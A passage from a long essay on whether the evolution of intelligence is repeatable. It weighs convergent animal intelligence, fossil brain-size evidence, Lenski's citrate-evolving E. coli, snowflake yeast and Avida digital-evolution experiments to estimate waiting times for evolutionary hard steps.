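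These studies covered sensory circuits, mostly in chickens and mice, which are not the animals that prompted questions about intelligence. The evidence from crows is more relevant because it concerns abstract categories and not just the processing of sights and sounds. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* describes neurons that represent the number of items in a set. These neurons are in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region that works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. Such centres evolved from the ventral pallium in birds, while the mammalian neocortex evolved from the dorsal pallium.

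### What the separate lineages had in common

Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once in Earth's history. Octopuses, crows and humans all have neurons, so convergence among such animals can't show how long neurons took to evolve.

Less visible inherited features could also matter. Eyes evolved in very different forms in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins (opsins) and some of the same regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the worm that gave rise to octopuses and humans might likewise have had some obscure feature that was essential for later intelligence and evolved only by extraordinary luck. Suppose that one planet in a million gets a worm whose nervous system can grow into a complex brain, and that such worms usually have several clever lineages among their descendants. All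 observers would live on these rare planets and find several clever lineages, just as we do.

Lineweaver goes further, arguing that animals that evolved eyes separately were independent for only about 12 percent of their history. They shared ancestors for roughly 3.5 billion years, then evolved separately for about 500 million. In his view, dolphins and humans both got large brains because they had inherited the same limited set of genetic switches, and a planet without those switches need not produce anything similar. The Conversation makes a related point about marsupial wolves and moles, flying birds and bats, and the many kinds of eye. These all arose within one group of animals that evolved only once and already had nerves, muscles and guts. People who look only for convergence will find many examples but overlook the cases where it didn't happen.

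In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell sorts these cases by whether the lineages produced the same trait with the same inherited developmental machinery. If they did, the repetition is mainly evidence of what that machinery tends to produce, and Gould could have accepted it. Repetition with different machinery is better evidence that the trait would appear in very different histories. By this standard, octopuses are stronger evidence than crows, and crows are stronger evidence than dolphins. Powell thinks that minds of a basic kind evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses.

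How much Lineweaver's objection matters depends on where the replay starts. If it starts from the first animals with nerves, every replay includes the shared genes, so octopuses and crows are fair evidence about what usually follows. If it starts from the young Earth, the objection is sound, because nothing guarantees that those histories produce a similar worm. But his figure of 12 percent overstates the problem, because for most of those 3.5 billion years our ancestors were single cells and had no brains to improve.

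The lineages also all evolved on Earth, and Shulman and Bostrom note that physics, the arrangement of the planets and Earth's geology may have been unusually favourable to intelligence. Such conditions would have helped every lineage, so we would see the same convergence whether or not Earth was unusually favourable. The most specific piece of luck anyone has proposed is the asteroid impact 66 million years ago.

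### Brain size in the fossil record

On one view, animal intelligence stagnated throughout the Mesozoic and began to rise only when an asteroid impact wiped out the dinosaurs. If so, crows and elephants are weaker evidence than they appear, because they owe their intelligence to the same accident as humans.

Brains rarely fossilise, so palaeontologists estimate their size from the inside of the skull. The usual measure of relative brain size is the encephalization quotient (EQ), the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body. The average living mammal has an EQ of 1. *Necdin*, a review article about a protein in nerve cells, repeats the conventional figures of about 0.25 for Mesozoic mammals and more than 7 for humans.

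Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence, took the fossil record as evidence that brains steadily improve. Lineweaver replies that we chose to plot relative brain size because ours is the largest. An elephant could plot relative nose length over the past 200 million years, find that it rose steadily among its ancestors, and conclude that evolution favours long noses. In the best-known graph of relative brain size in vertebrates, most lineages other than birds, dolphins, and the hoofed and carnivorous mammals stayed at about the same level after they split from ours.

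Lineweaver is right that the rise of the human lineage guarantees nothing about other animals. But nobody selected the bird and dolphin lineages for leading to humans, so they are still evidence that large brains can evolve more than once. Newer work also finds no general upward trend in relative brain size. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, show that the relation between brain mass and body mass is curved on logarithmic scales, although researchers routinely fit a straight line. Measures based on the straight line therefore understate the relative brain size of very large animals. After accounting for the curve, they find a trend towards larger relative brain mass in only three orders of mammals. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* notes that the same curve appears in birds.

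Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, analysed 34 new scans of skulls from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) and the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), along with older data. Mammals rapidly evolved larger bodies in the Paleocene as they moved into the niches that the dinosaurs had left, but their brains grew more slowly, so relative brain size fell below its Mesozoic level. It rose sharply only in the Eocene, independently in several groups, including primates, rodents, carnivores and the group that contains whales and dolphins. Most of the growth was in the neocortex and in a region that controls eye movements. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that larger brains became an advantage once ecosystems had filled up and competition had intensified.

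The impact first led to a fall in relative brain size, which rose only about 10 million years later. Bertrand and colleagues also describe earlier pulses of brain growth, during the Mesozoic, among the ancestors of living mammals. In these pulses the sense of smell improved and the neocortex first appeared. Neuron counts also suggest early change, since Kverková and colleagues place one of their four shifts on the branch leading to mammals, before marsupials and placentals separated. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* dates that separation to between 147 and 160 million years ago, at least 80 million years before the impact.

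Some researchers have argued that large dinosaurs were clever. According to *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, one estimate of the neurons in *Tyrannosaurus rex* led to the claim that the animal was highly intelligent, and a critique disputed the count. I would not put much weight on the claim, because such estimates depend heavily on whether the brain resembled a bird's or a reptile's, which we can't determine from a skull.

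The later rises in particular groups are also hard to date. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* finds two increases in relative brain size in the elephant lineage, in the late Oligocene and early Miocene, tens of millions of years after the impact. Most authors had also identified two rapid increases in whales and dolphins, but Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, trace part of this pattern to inconsistent methods of estimating body size.

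The impact may still have been necessary for mammals to evolve large brains. If it was, the independent evolution of large brains in primates, elephants and dolphins shows what tends to happen after such a catastrophe, but not how often a planet has one at a suitable time. There is less reason to think octopuses needed the impact, but their soft bodies leave few fossils, so we may never know when their brains grew.

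### From clever animals to humans

Shulman and Bostrom warn that the brains of octopuses and crows may work in ways that are hard to extend to human-like intelligence, even if the animals' behaviour looks general. Chess programs can outplay any human, but the methods behind them don't easily transfer to other tasks. If a crow's brain has a similar limit, we can learn little from the evolution of crows about how long human-like intelligence should take to evolve.

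Lineweaver concludes that human-like intelligence is specific to one species and is not a convergent feature of evolution. He argues that large-brained animals have had plenty of time to evolve it, since dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. If there were a general niche for intelligence, something should have filled it a billion years ago. Even heads evolved only once among some 60 major branches of life. Other species on Earth are more closely related to us than any alien could be, so if none of them has human-like intelligence, he thinks humans must be alone in the universe.

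The point about a niche a billion years ago seems weak, because niches depend on what has already evolved. Nothing could fill a woodpecker's niche before there were trees. The argument from relatedness doesn't account for the number of trials. Animals on each planet that has them get a chance to produce a first civilization, and our relatives' failure to produce a second one on Earth doesn't show that such chances are always poor.

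Humans may also be the reason no second species has evolved human-like intelligence yet. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans drove many species extinct, including the other hominins, and are now the planet's dominant tool-users. If the first species with human-like intelligence usually prevents the next, observers will usually find themselves alone, however easily such intelligence evolves. Lineweaver acknowledges that the first animals with heads could have suppressed later ones in the same way.

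Observers would usually be alone even without any suppression. If clever animals produced a species with human-like intelligence once every 50 million years on average, the chance of a second appearing within 200,000 years of the first (roughly the age of our species) would be only 0.4 percent. If the average were 50 billion years, a second species would be even less likely, but we should expect to find none in either case.

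The time before humans appeared is more informative. If large-brained animals took a million years on average to produce human-like intelligence, the chance of 20 million years passing without it would be about two in a billion. If the average were 20 million years, the chance would be 37 percent. So the last step is probably not extremely quick, but these 20 million years are consistent with an average of 20 million years, 20 billion or more. Dolphins are also a poor test of the step, because they have no hands. Australia is perhaps a better one. Its mammals diversified separately after the dinosaurs died out and, as The Conversation points out, have included marsupial moles and wolves but never marsupial humans. Competition from *Homo sapiens* can't explain that, because people arrived only at the very end of the period.

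The other hominins, the species on the human branch after it split from the chimpanzees', are the closest thing to a second case. *From fossils to mind* puts the human brain at three to four times the volume of those of other hominids (in current usage, a group that includes the great apes). But Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed or built a city, so we can't tell whether they would have developed a civilization.

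Neanderthals are not much use as an independent trial because their ancestors separated from ours less than a million years ago, when almost all of the evolution toward human-like intelligence had already happened. They are better evidence about whether one intelligent species suppresses others. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) suggests that Earth might have had at least two species with human-like intelligence at once if something had not prevented it. If modern humans displaced the Neanderthals, then one intelligent species removed another, but the two were close relatives competing for the same food, so humans would not necessarily have the same effect on octopuses.

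The same paper questions whether human intelligence is unusual enough to need a special explanation, given that crows and several kinds of mammals also use tools. Tool use in other animals helps to explain where human abilities came from, but it doesn't show that the gap between those animals and humans is small. No other living species has language or cumulative culture on the human scale.

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists three possibilities that fit the animal evidence. Human-like intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a simple worm. There may be a hard step between animals like crows or monkeys and humans. Or the worm may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, which observers find in their ancestry because they could not exist without it. Complex learning, memory and tool use evolved in several lineages. This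 convergence supports the view that, given that worm and this planet, they will evolve within about half a billion years. It doesn't show which of the three possibilities is correct, or how long life, complex cells or the first neurons should take to evolve.

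## Replay experiments with living organisms

When biologists compare species to test whether evolution is repeatable, they don't control where the lineages started or know how many failed. With organisms that breed quickly, they can set the starting point and count the failures. Such small-scale replays are now routine, although Gould thought that nobody could ever replay the tape of life. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the results.

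### Four ways to replay evolution

In a parallel replay, researchers start several populations from one ancestor, keep them under identical conditions and see how far they diverge. In an analytic replay, they freeze samples along the way, then thaw them to restart evolution from different points in a population's past. This is the closest anyone has come to Gould's thought experiment. In a historical difference experiment, researchers let populations evolve apart, then move them to one shared environment to see whether they become alike again. Islands provide a rough natural version of the same design.

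Parallel replays test for what Beatty calls unpredictability, because all the populations start out the same. Historical difference experiments test for causal dependence, and analytic replays can show when in a population's past that dependence arose.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies of 17 species. Thirty-five used parallel replays, 14 used historical differences and only five used analytic replays. Replicate populations usually reached similar fitness, but were less alike in their other traits and least alike in their mutations. Exceptions included five populations of algae that evolved in air rich in carbon dioxide and adapted in two very different ways.

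The evidence from islands is just as mixed. Anole lizards on separate Caribbean islands evolved similar leg and tail lengths for similar habitats, and in a field experiment, lizards that had only narrow perches evolved shorter limbs. But New Zealand had no native ground-living mammals, and its animals came to look unlike those anywhere else. They included kiwis, moas, flightless wrens, giant snails and a bat that spends part of its life on the ground. Blount and colleagues notice that close relatives tend to adapt in the same way, while distant relatives do so less often. The anoles already shared most of their genes and development before they reached their islands.

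Natural replicates also don't show what fraction of lineages evolve a trait when they have the chance. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions and never evolved them. In a laboratory experiment, researchers know exactly how many populations had the chance to evolve a trait.

### Citrate in Lenski's bacteria

The longest-running replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski's laboratory founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move one-hundredth of each culture into fresh medium containing a little glucose, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample. All 12 populations now grow faster than the ancestor and have larger cells. Many of their beneficial mutations are in the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA.

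The medium also contains plenty of citrate. Many bacteria can live on citrate, but *E. coli* can't use it when oxygen is present, and microbiologists partly define the species by that inability. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that for more than 30,000 generations no population used citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* dates the first weak citrate users, which appeared in one population, to about generation 31,000. By generation 33,000, stronger ones had increased that population's size several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the trait by generation 65,000.

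The ability to use citrate might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time. Or it might have needed several mutations, with the earlier ones spreading for reasons unrelated to citrate. To find out, the team restarted the population from clones taken at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. If one rare mutation was enough, early clones should have evolved the trait as often as late ones. But it re-evolved only from clones of generation 20,000 or later. By then, some preparatory mutation must have made the trait more likely to evolve, an effect the researchers call potentiation.

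The mutation that first produced the trait changed when an existing gene is active. The gene, *citT*, encodes a transporter that brings citrate into the cell, but in *E. coli* it is normally active only without oxygen. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found that a duplication had placed a copy of *citT* next to a promoter (a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on) that works in oxygen. This change alone has only an extremely weak effect, according to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*. One reason is that the transporter expels succinate, which is also food, in exchange for the citrate. A later mutation increased production of a second transporter, DctA, which brings the succinate back.

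The effect of the earlier mutations is less obvious. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that using citrate would have slightly benefited the original ancestor. But citrate users would then have had to compete with mutants that had made much larger gains on glucose. Adaptation to glucose later made citrate use harmful. Between generations 10,000 and 29,000, further mutations made it slightly beneficial again, some of which seem to have been adaptations to acetate, a by-product of glucose. By that time, large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to get better at using citrate.

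The chance of evolving the trait therefore changed over time, probably falling as the bacteria adapted to glucose and rising again later. So the constant-rate model was wrong even for a flask where conditions hardly changed for decades.

### The same trait in nine weeks

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) argue that the daily transfers in Lenski's experiment caused most of the delay in evolving citrate use. His bacteria use up their glucose within a day. A mutant that can live on citrate then has only the rest of that day to benefit before the next transfer, which discards 99 percent of the cells. A single mutant that hasn't yet divided has a one in 100 chance of reaching the next flask.

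Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave their bacteria much longer. Some flasks had citrate as the only food, while others also had enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, after which the bacteria had only citrate until the end of the week. The team obtained 46 independent citrate users. The quickest took about 12 generations, and efficient ones appeared within 100. Strains without *citT* never evolved the ability to use citrate, and the citrate users that the team sequenced had the same kinds of mutation as Lenski's.

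Most of these mutants came from K-12, a different laboratory strain. But the team also used Lenski's starting strain, and 6 of 12 flasks produced citrate users within nine weeks. This result matters most for the dispute, because those bacteria had none of the mutations that Lenski's population accumulated over its first 20,000 generations. The comparison is not exact, though, because the mutants grew only weakly on citrate, and five of the six arose in flasks with glycerol. Only one came from the medium with glucose, which Lenski uses. Van Hofwegen and colleagues suggest that extra gene copies are less of a burden when cells grow slowly, as they do on glycerol.

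Lenski's strain is also missing five DNA letters in a gene called *dcuS*. This prevents it from making DctA, so it needs an additional mutation before it can use citrate efficiently. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a later letter from the same side of the dispute, stresses that K-12 doesn't need that mutation.

*Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016), a commentary published alongside the 2016 study, proposes that the usual first step is a duplication of the whole citrate region. Such duplications are common. For most sites in the chromosome of *Salmonella*, a related bacterium, about one cell in 1,000 to 10,000 carries a duplication. Duplications are unstable, however, and can slow growth on glucose. A week without glucose lets cells with extra copies multiply and acquire better mutations. With daily transfers,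 the duplications tend to disappear before those mutations arise. On this account, a preparatory mutation isn't needed to explain the 15-year delay.

Blount and Lenski disputed both the claim about speed and the criticism of historical contingency. The 2018 review acknowledges that other citrate users exist, but says isolating them took "prolonged, intense, and focused selection".

I think each side is right about its own experiment. Unstable duplications should have hindered early and late clones alike, so they do not by themselves explain why Lenski's replays succeeded only from generation 20,000 onwards. The replays are good evidence that history changed the odds, but they don't show that the preparatory mutation was indispensable, and the six flasks suggest it wasn't, at least for weak citrate use. Van Hofwegen and colleagues go too far when they write that Lenski's results negate Gould's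 idea of contingency. They also calculate that about one cell in 10^14 would acquire both the *citT* and *dctA* mutations without selection, which they note is close to the number of cells Lenski had gone through. The match proves little, because weak citrate users appeared some 2,000 generations before strong ones, so a single cell did not have to acquire both mutations at once.

A rough calculation shows how much the selection regime matters. By generation 65,000, Lenski's populations had spent about 750,000 generations without citrate use (11 populations for 65,000 generations each, and one for 31,000) and had evolved it once. If the rate was constant, the expected time is about 750,000 generations, or roughly 340 years at the experiment's pace. In the weekly flasks, half the populations of the same strain succeeded within nine weeks, so the expected time is about 13 weeks, more than a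 thousand times shorter. Neither figure is precise. The first rests on a single success and on a constant rate that the replays contradict, and the second comes mostly from flasks with glycerol. But the organism and its genes were the same, and the main changes were how long the bacteria starved each week and which second food they received.

So the waiting time for citrate use to evolve in *E. coli* depends on the regime. The same is presumably true of eukaryotes and large brains, but nobody knows what regime they evolved under.

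### Adaptation, chance and history

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues described a well-known historical difference experiment that used Lenski's populations to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history. They took one clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose, another sugar. A rise in the average fitness of all 36 populations is the effect of adaptation. Differences among the three populations with the same founder are the effect of chance, and differences that persist between the descendants of different founders are the effect of history.

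At the start, the 12 clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but their descendants soon reached similar fitness. Selection had erased most of the effect of history on fitness. That history was short, however, because Lenski's bacteria go through 2,000 generations in about a year.

Differences that built up over a longer history are harder for evolution to erase. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes an experiment in which four wild strains of *E. coli*, and versions of them with one added mutation, evolved for 2,000 generations in each of four environments. Chance had little effect on their final fitness. The differences between the wild strains still affected it, and in two of the environments they contributed more than adaptation did.

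Even complete convergence in fitness would not show that populations had evolved the same abilities, because equally fit populations can have very different ones. According to Blount and colleagues, populations that do equally well in the environment where they evolved often do unequally well elsewhere. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that history affected the viruses' genes but not the traits measured. The evolution of intelligence depends on whether one particular ability appears, which fitness measurements can't show. Eleven of Lenski's populations, for example, have adapted very well to their flasks without ever evolving the ability to use most of the food in them.

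A lineage's early success can be a poor guide to its future. Another of Lenski's populations contained two competing lineages, and the one that eventually won was less fit at first. When Woods and colleagues replayed the contest from frozen clones, they found that the eventual winners were more likely to produce new mutations with large benefits, because of how mutations in two of their genes interacted. Meyer and colleagues replayed the evolution of a virus that evolved a new way to enter *E. coli*. The virus could do so only if the bacteria had first evolved certain mutations. An innovation may therefore depend on an earlier change in another species.

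Repeatability and dependence on history often occur in the same experiment. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that populations of starving bacteria evolved in very similar ways, yet many of their mutations were beneficial only if certain others had come first. This dependence hardly affects the outcome if every population is likely to acquire the earlier mutation, but it matters when that mutation is rare or competing mutations can block it.

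### Multicellular yeast

Yeast experiments are more relevant to the evolution of human-like intelligence than experiments with citrate-digesting bacteria, because they reproduce a small part of a major transition, the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. Researchers start with single-celled yeast and select for fast sinking in a tube of liquid. This favours clusters, which sink faster than single cells. In as little as seven days, the yeast begin to form branching clusters that look like snowflakes.

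*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces the change to the loss of one gene, *ACE2*. Without it, new cells stay attached to their mother cells. The clusters reproduce by breaking apart under their own internal strain, and each new cluster descends from a single cell. The cells in a cluster are therefore nearly always genetically identical, which removes most of the potential for conflict between them. A new mutation also soon affects whole clusters, so selection can act on clusters as units. All of this follows from the way the cells are attached and needed no special adaptations.

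In *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution*, Wang, Driscoll and Travisano (2024) applied similar selection to *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a yeast whose lineage separated from that of baker's yeast more than 100 million years ago. It also became multicellular, through mutations in *ACE2* or another gene, *AIM44*. By Powell's standard, this is the weaker kind of convergence, because both yeasts inherited much of the same machinery for separating their cells.

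Other work examines what happens after the first clusters form. In one long-term experiment, researchers selected daily for larger clusters in five populations of snowflake yeast for 600 days. The yeast lacked working mitochondria, the structures that normally let cells use oxygen. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* uses these populations to study Hsp90, a protein found in all eukaryotes that helps other proteins fold. Changes in how Hsp90 acts on those proteins can produce new cluster forms that are heritable and beneficial. A protein much older than the clusters thus helps make multicellular evolution possible in yeast.

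The experiments make it unlikely that simple clusters were a hard step for organisms like yeast, but they don't show that multicellular life takes only a week to evolve. Losses usually evolve much faster than gains of the same size, because there are many more ways to break a gene than to build one. The yeast also began with everything that eukaryotes had already evolved, and the researchers selected strongly for cluster size every day. No yeast population has come close to the further transition from clusters to animals with nerves and muscles.

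### Rates beyond the reach of experiments

Replay experiments are good for measuring evolutionary steps that take days or decades. Some of these steps are repeatable, while others depend on earlier accidents. The populations tend to be close relatives, which makes repetition more likely. Histories that diverged when Earth was young would have had billions of years to become different, so the high repeatability seen in the laboratory is probably an upper limit for them.

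Replay experiments are too small and short to show how long the slowest transitions take. If an event takes an entire biosphere one billion years on average, the chance of it happening within 30 years, even in a laboratory the size of Earth, is only three in 100 million. If the average were a trillion years, the chance would be a thousand times smaller. The event would almost certainly not happen in either case, so no realistic number of flasks could distinguish between the two.

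Researchers can sometimes make a trait evolve sooner by choosing better experimental conditions, as Van Hofwegen and colleagues did. But they knew which ability they wanted, which gene provided it and which food would favor bacteria that had it. Nobody knows as much about the origin of eukaryotes. If the wrong transfer schedule can change the expected time for one bacterial trait a thousandfold, a failure to evolve a eukaryote in the laboratory would be very weak evidence of how long eukaryotes should have taken to evolve on the early Earth.

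## Replay experiments with digital organisms

Programs that copy themselves evolve much faster than bacteria, and researchers can restart them exactly from any moment in their past. Escondo and Ferguson, in *Summarizing Populations*, ran 176 million replays of a very simple digital system, each of which took a fraction of a second. White and Adami, in *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation*, followed 501 populations of more elaborate programs as they adapted to identical environments. Ferguson (2024) points out that with so many runs, researchers can often measure the range and distribution of outcomes instead of trying to predict them. That includes the distribution of waiting times, which no laboratory could measure for a trait as slow to evolve as citrate use. However, the organisms are far simpler than any bacterium, and their populations are far smaller than bacterial ones.

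### How Avida works

Most of this work uses Avida, a software platform that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each organism in Avida is a short program with its own virtual processor. Its genome is a loop of instructions from a list of 26. Some of the instructions in the loop copy the whole genome, one instruction at a time, into a new region of memory. Copying sometimes introduces mutations, which replace an instruction with a random one, delete an instruction or add one. When the copy is finished, the organism divides and its offspring replaces another organism, so the population size stays constant.

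Programs that copy themselves sooner leave more descendants, without researchers choosing the parents. A program can copy itself sooner by copying more efficiently or by getting more processor time. Researchers decide what earns extra time, and they usually reward logic functions. An organism that reads in binary numbers and outputs exactly the right answer runs faster for the rest of its life.

### Fifty attempts to evolve one function

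In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied how a function called EQU ("equals") evolves. To perform it, an organism must compare two strings of 32 binary digits and output a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction in the organisms' genetic code is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus other instructions to move the intermediate results around. The shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.

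Performing EQU multiplied an organism's processor time by 32. Each of eight simpler functions multiplied it by between 2 and 16, depending on how many NANDs the function needed. These factors compounded, so an organism that performed all nine functions got about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

Every population started with 3,600 identical organisms that could copy themselves but could not perform any logic function. Each ran for 100,000 updates, or about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. An update is the time in which organisms execute 30 instructions on average. Of 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU. In principle 16 mutations would have been enough, but the lineages that evolved it took between 51 and 721 mutational steps. The parents of the first EQU performers could already perform four to eight of the eight simpler functions.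 No single simpler function was indispensable, since each was missing from at least one of these parents.

The team then tried 36 other environments, each of which gave no reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each environment, and in 124 of 360 populations overall. In a final set of 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it, even though they tested more genotypes: 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards.

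Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that the experiment confirmed this. The reply is a fair defence of Darwin, but it is less helpful for judging how long a transition on Earth should have taken, because nobody knows whether each stage that led to eukaryotes was useful to the cells that had it.

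### Harmful mutations that helped

Because Avida records every ancestor, the team could examine each mutation that led to EQU. In one population they studied closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The mutation immediately before EQU was one of the harmful ones. It destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism lost EQU, so the harmful mutation was necessary for the new function.

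In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on the harmful step. A population that could only take steps that raised fitness would have missed those three routes, although it might have found others.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in a commentary, explain why such pairs evolve more easily in Avida than in most real organisms. A mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction s lasts about 1/s generations before selection removes it. If the harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and its partner at rate μ₂, the pair becomes established at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s. This is μ₂/s times the rate for a single favourable mutation, which is about μ₁. Avida's mutation rate in this experiment was 0.0025 per instruction, so if s is one half, pairs become established at about 1/200 of the single-mutation rate. If μ₂ were one in a billion,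 the fraction would be 1 in 500 million.

Organisms that copy their genes accurately should therefore be much less likely to evolve by routes that require a harmful first step. Researchers usually set high mutation rates in Avida to make up for its small populations and short genomes, but this does not speed up single mutations and pairs of mutations equally.

### Estimating a waiting time from unfinished runs

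Barton and Zuidema asked whether anyone could predict how long a function such as EQU should take to evolve. Lenski and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate, although 27 of the 50 populations had not evolved EQU when their runs ended.

As with planets that succeed by a deadline, averaging only the successful runs would give too short a time. The unfinished runs also contain information, since each shows that EQU can take longer than 100,000 updates. If the chance of success per update is constant, the best estimate of the expected time is the total running time divided by the number of successes. A successful run counts up to the moment of success, and an unfinished run counts in full. (The estimate of 750,000 generations for citrate use came from the same method.)

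The expected time to success can be estimated from the share of successful runs, even when the exact times are not available. If the chance of success per update is constant, the share of runs that succeed within T updates should be about 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is the expected time. Setting this equal to 23/50, with T at 100,000 updates, gives a τ of about 160,000 updates. With only 50 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 110,000 to 250,000. Under the same assumption, the successful runs alone would average about 45,000 updates, less than a third of the expected time.

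| Functions rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU | Expected time, if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 | About 160,000 updates |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 | About 240,000 updates |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 | At least 1.7 million updates (95% confidence) |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The data set no upper limit on the expected time in the last row. Its fifty failed runs total 5 million updates, which would be unlikely if the expected time were below 1.7 million updates, but they fit an expected time of a trillion equally well. If only one sequence of 19 instructions could perform EQU, a blind search would have to test about 10^27 sequences, which would take 10^19 such runs. Many sequences can perform it, so the real figure should be much lower, but we can't estimate how much lower from these 50 runs.

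A constant rate is also a doubtful assumption. No population in the main experiment evolved EQU before it had several simpler functions, so the chance must have been very low at the start and risen later. The chance can also fall over time if populations get stuck. Escondo and Ferguson evolved strings of 20 binary digits for 100 generations, and in their exploratory runs the vast majority of populations that reached the highest possible fitness did so within the first 25 generations. Most of the others were probably trapped on lower peaks, and their expected time could be far longer than the formula suggests.

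Researchers could check this by continuing the unfinished runs. If the rate for EQU is constant, about 12 of the 27 unfinished populations should succeed in the next 100,000 updates. Many more successes would mean that the rate was still rising, while none would suggest that the populations had reached dead ends. Researchers can't run this test on planets where intelligence didn't evolve.

### Why the estimate holds for only one world

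The expected time of 160,000 updates applies to Avida with a particular ancestor, mutation rate, population size and set of rewards. Removing the rewards for simpler functions made the expected time at least ten times longer, although the organisms and the target stayed the same. In *The Evolutionary Potential of Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, Bryson (2012) tested other changes to Avida in seven environments, and lists three influences on what a population can evolve: its earlier history, the kinds of mutation it undergoes and the design of its virtual hardware.

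Even fitness landscapes generated with the same settings can differ greatly in how hard it is to reach the highest fitness. Escondo and Ferguson randomly generated 100 such landscapes and ran 100 populations on each. On 80 of the landscapes, no population reached the highest fitness within 100 generations. On one landscape, 93 populations did, so someone who had studied only that landscape would have concluded that the task was easy.

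The University of Vermont describes a project that evolves artificial organisms in 105 different changing environments instead of one. More environments give a better idea of how much results vary between digital worlds, but we still don't know which of them, if any, resembles the early Earth.

Avida experiments also usually skip the origin of life. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), most begin with a self-copying program that a person designed. Programs that can copy themselves are rare among possible Avida genomes, as *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) explains, and how a program copies itself affects how much complexity its descendants can evolve. Populations that started with a different replicator might therefore take a very different amount of time to evolve EQU, and on a planet nobody chooses a good replicator in advance.

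### How much the past matters

The citrate experiment measured the influence of history in a single population, but digital experiments can vary the length of that history and repeat each case many times. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved adapted populations into new environments and found that they adjusted quickly, although their past still affected their fitness. The effect of history was larger, and adaptation was slower, when the new environment resembled the old one.

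Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, tested whether a longer evolutionary history has a stronger influence on later evolution. They evolved 10 populations from one ancestor for 500,000 updates, or about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. From each population they took the most common genotype after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. Each of these 30 genotypes founded 10 new populations in each of two environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. One environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

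When the old functions still earned rewards, the effect of history on final fitness depended on how long that history was. After a short history, adaptation to the new environment had several times as much effect as history did, but after the longest, history mattered at least as much as adaptation. When only new functions earned rewards, adaptation came to matter more than even the longest history within a few thousand updates.

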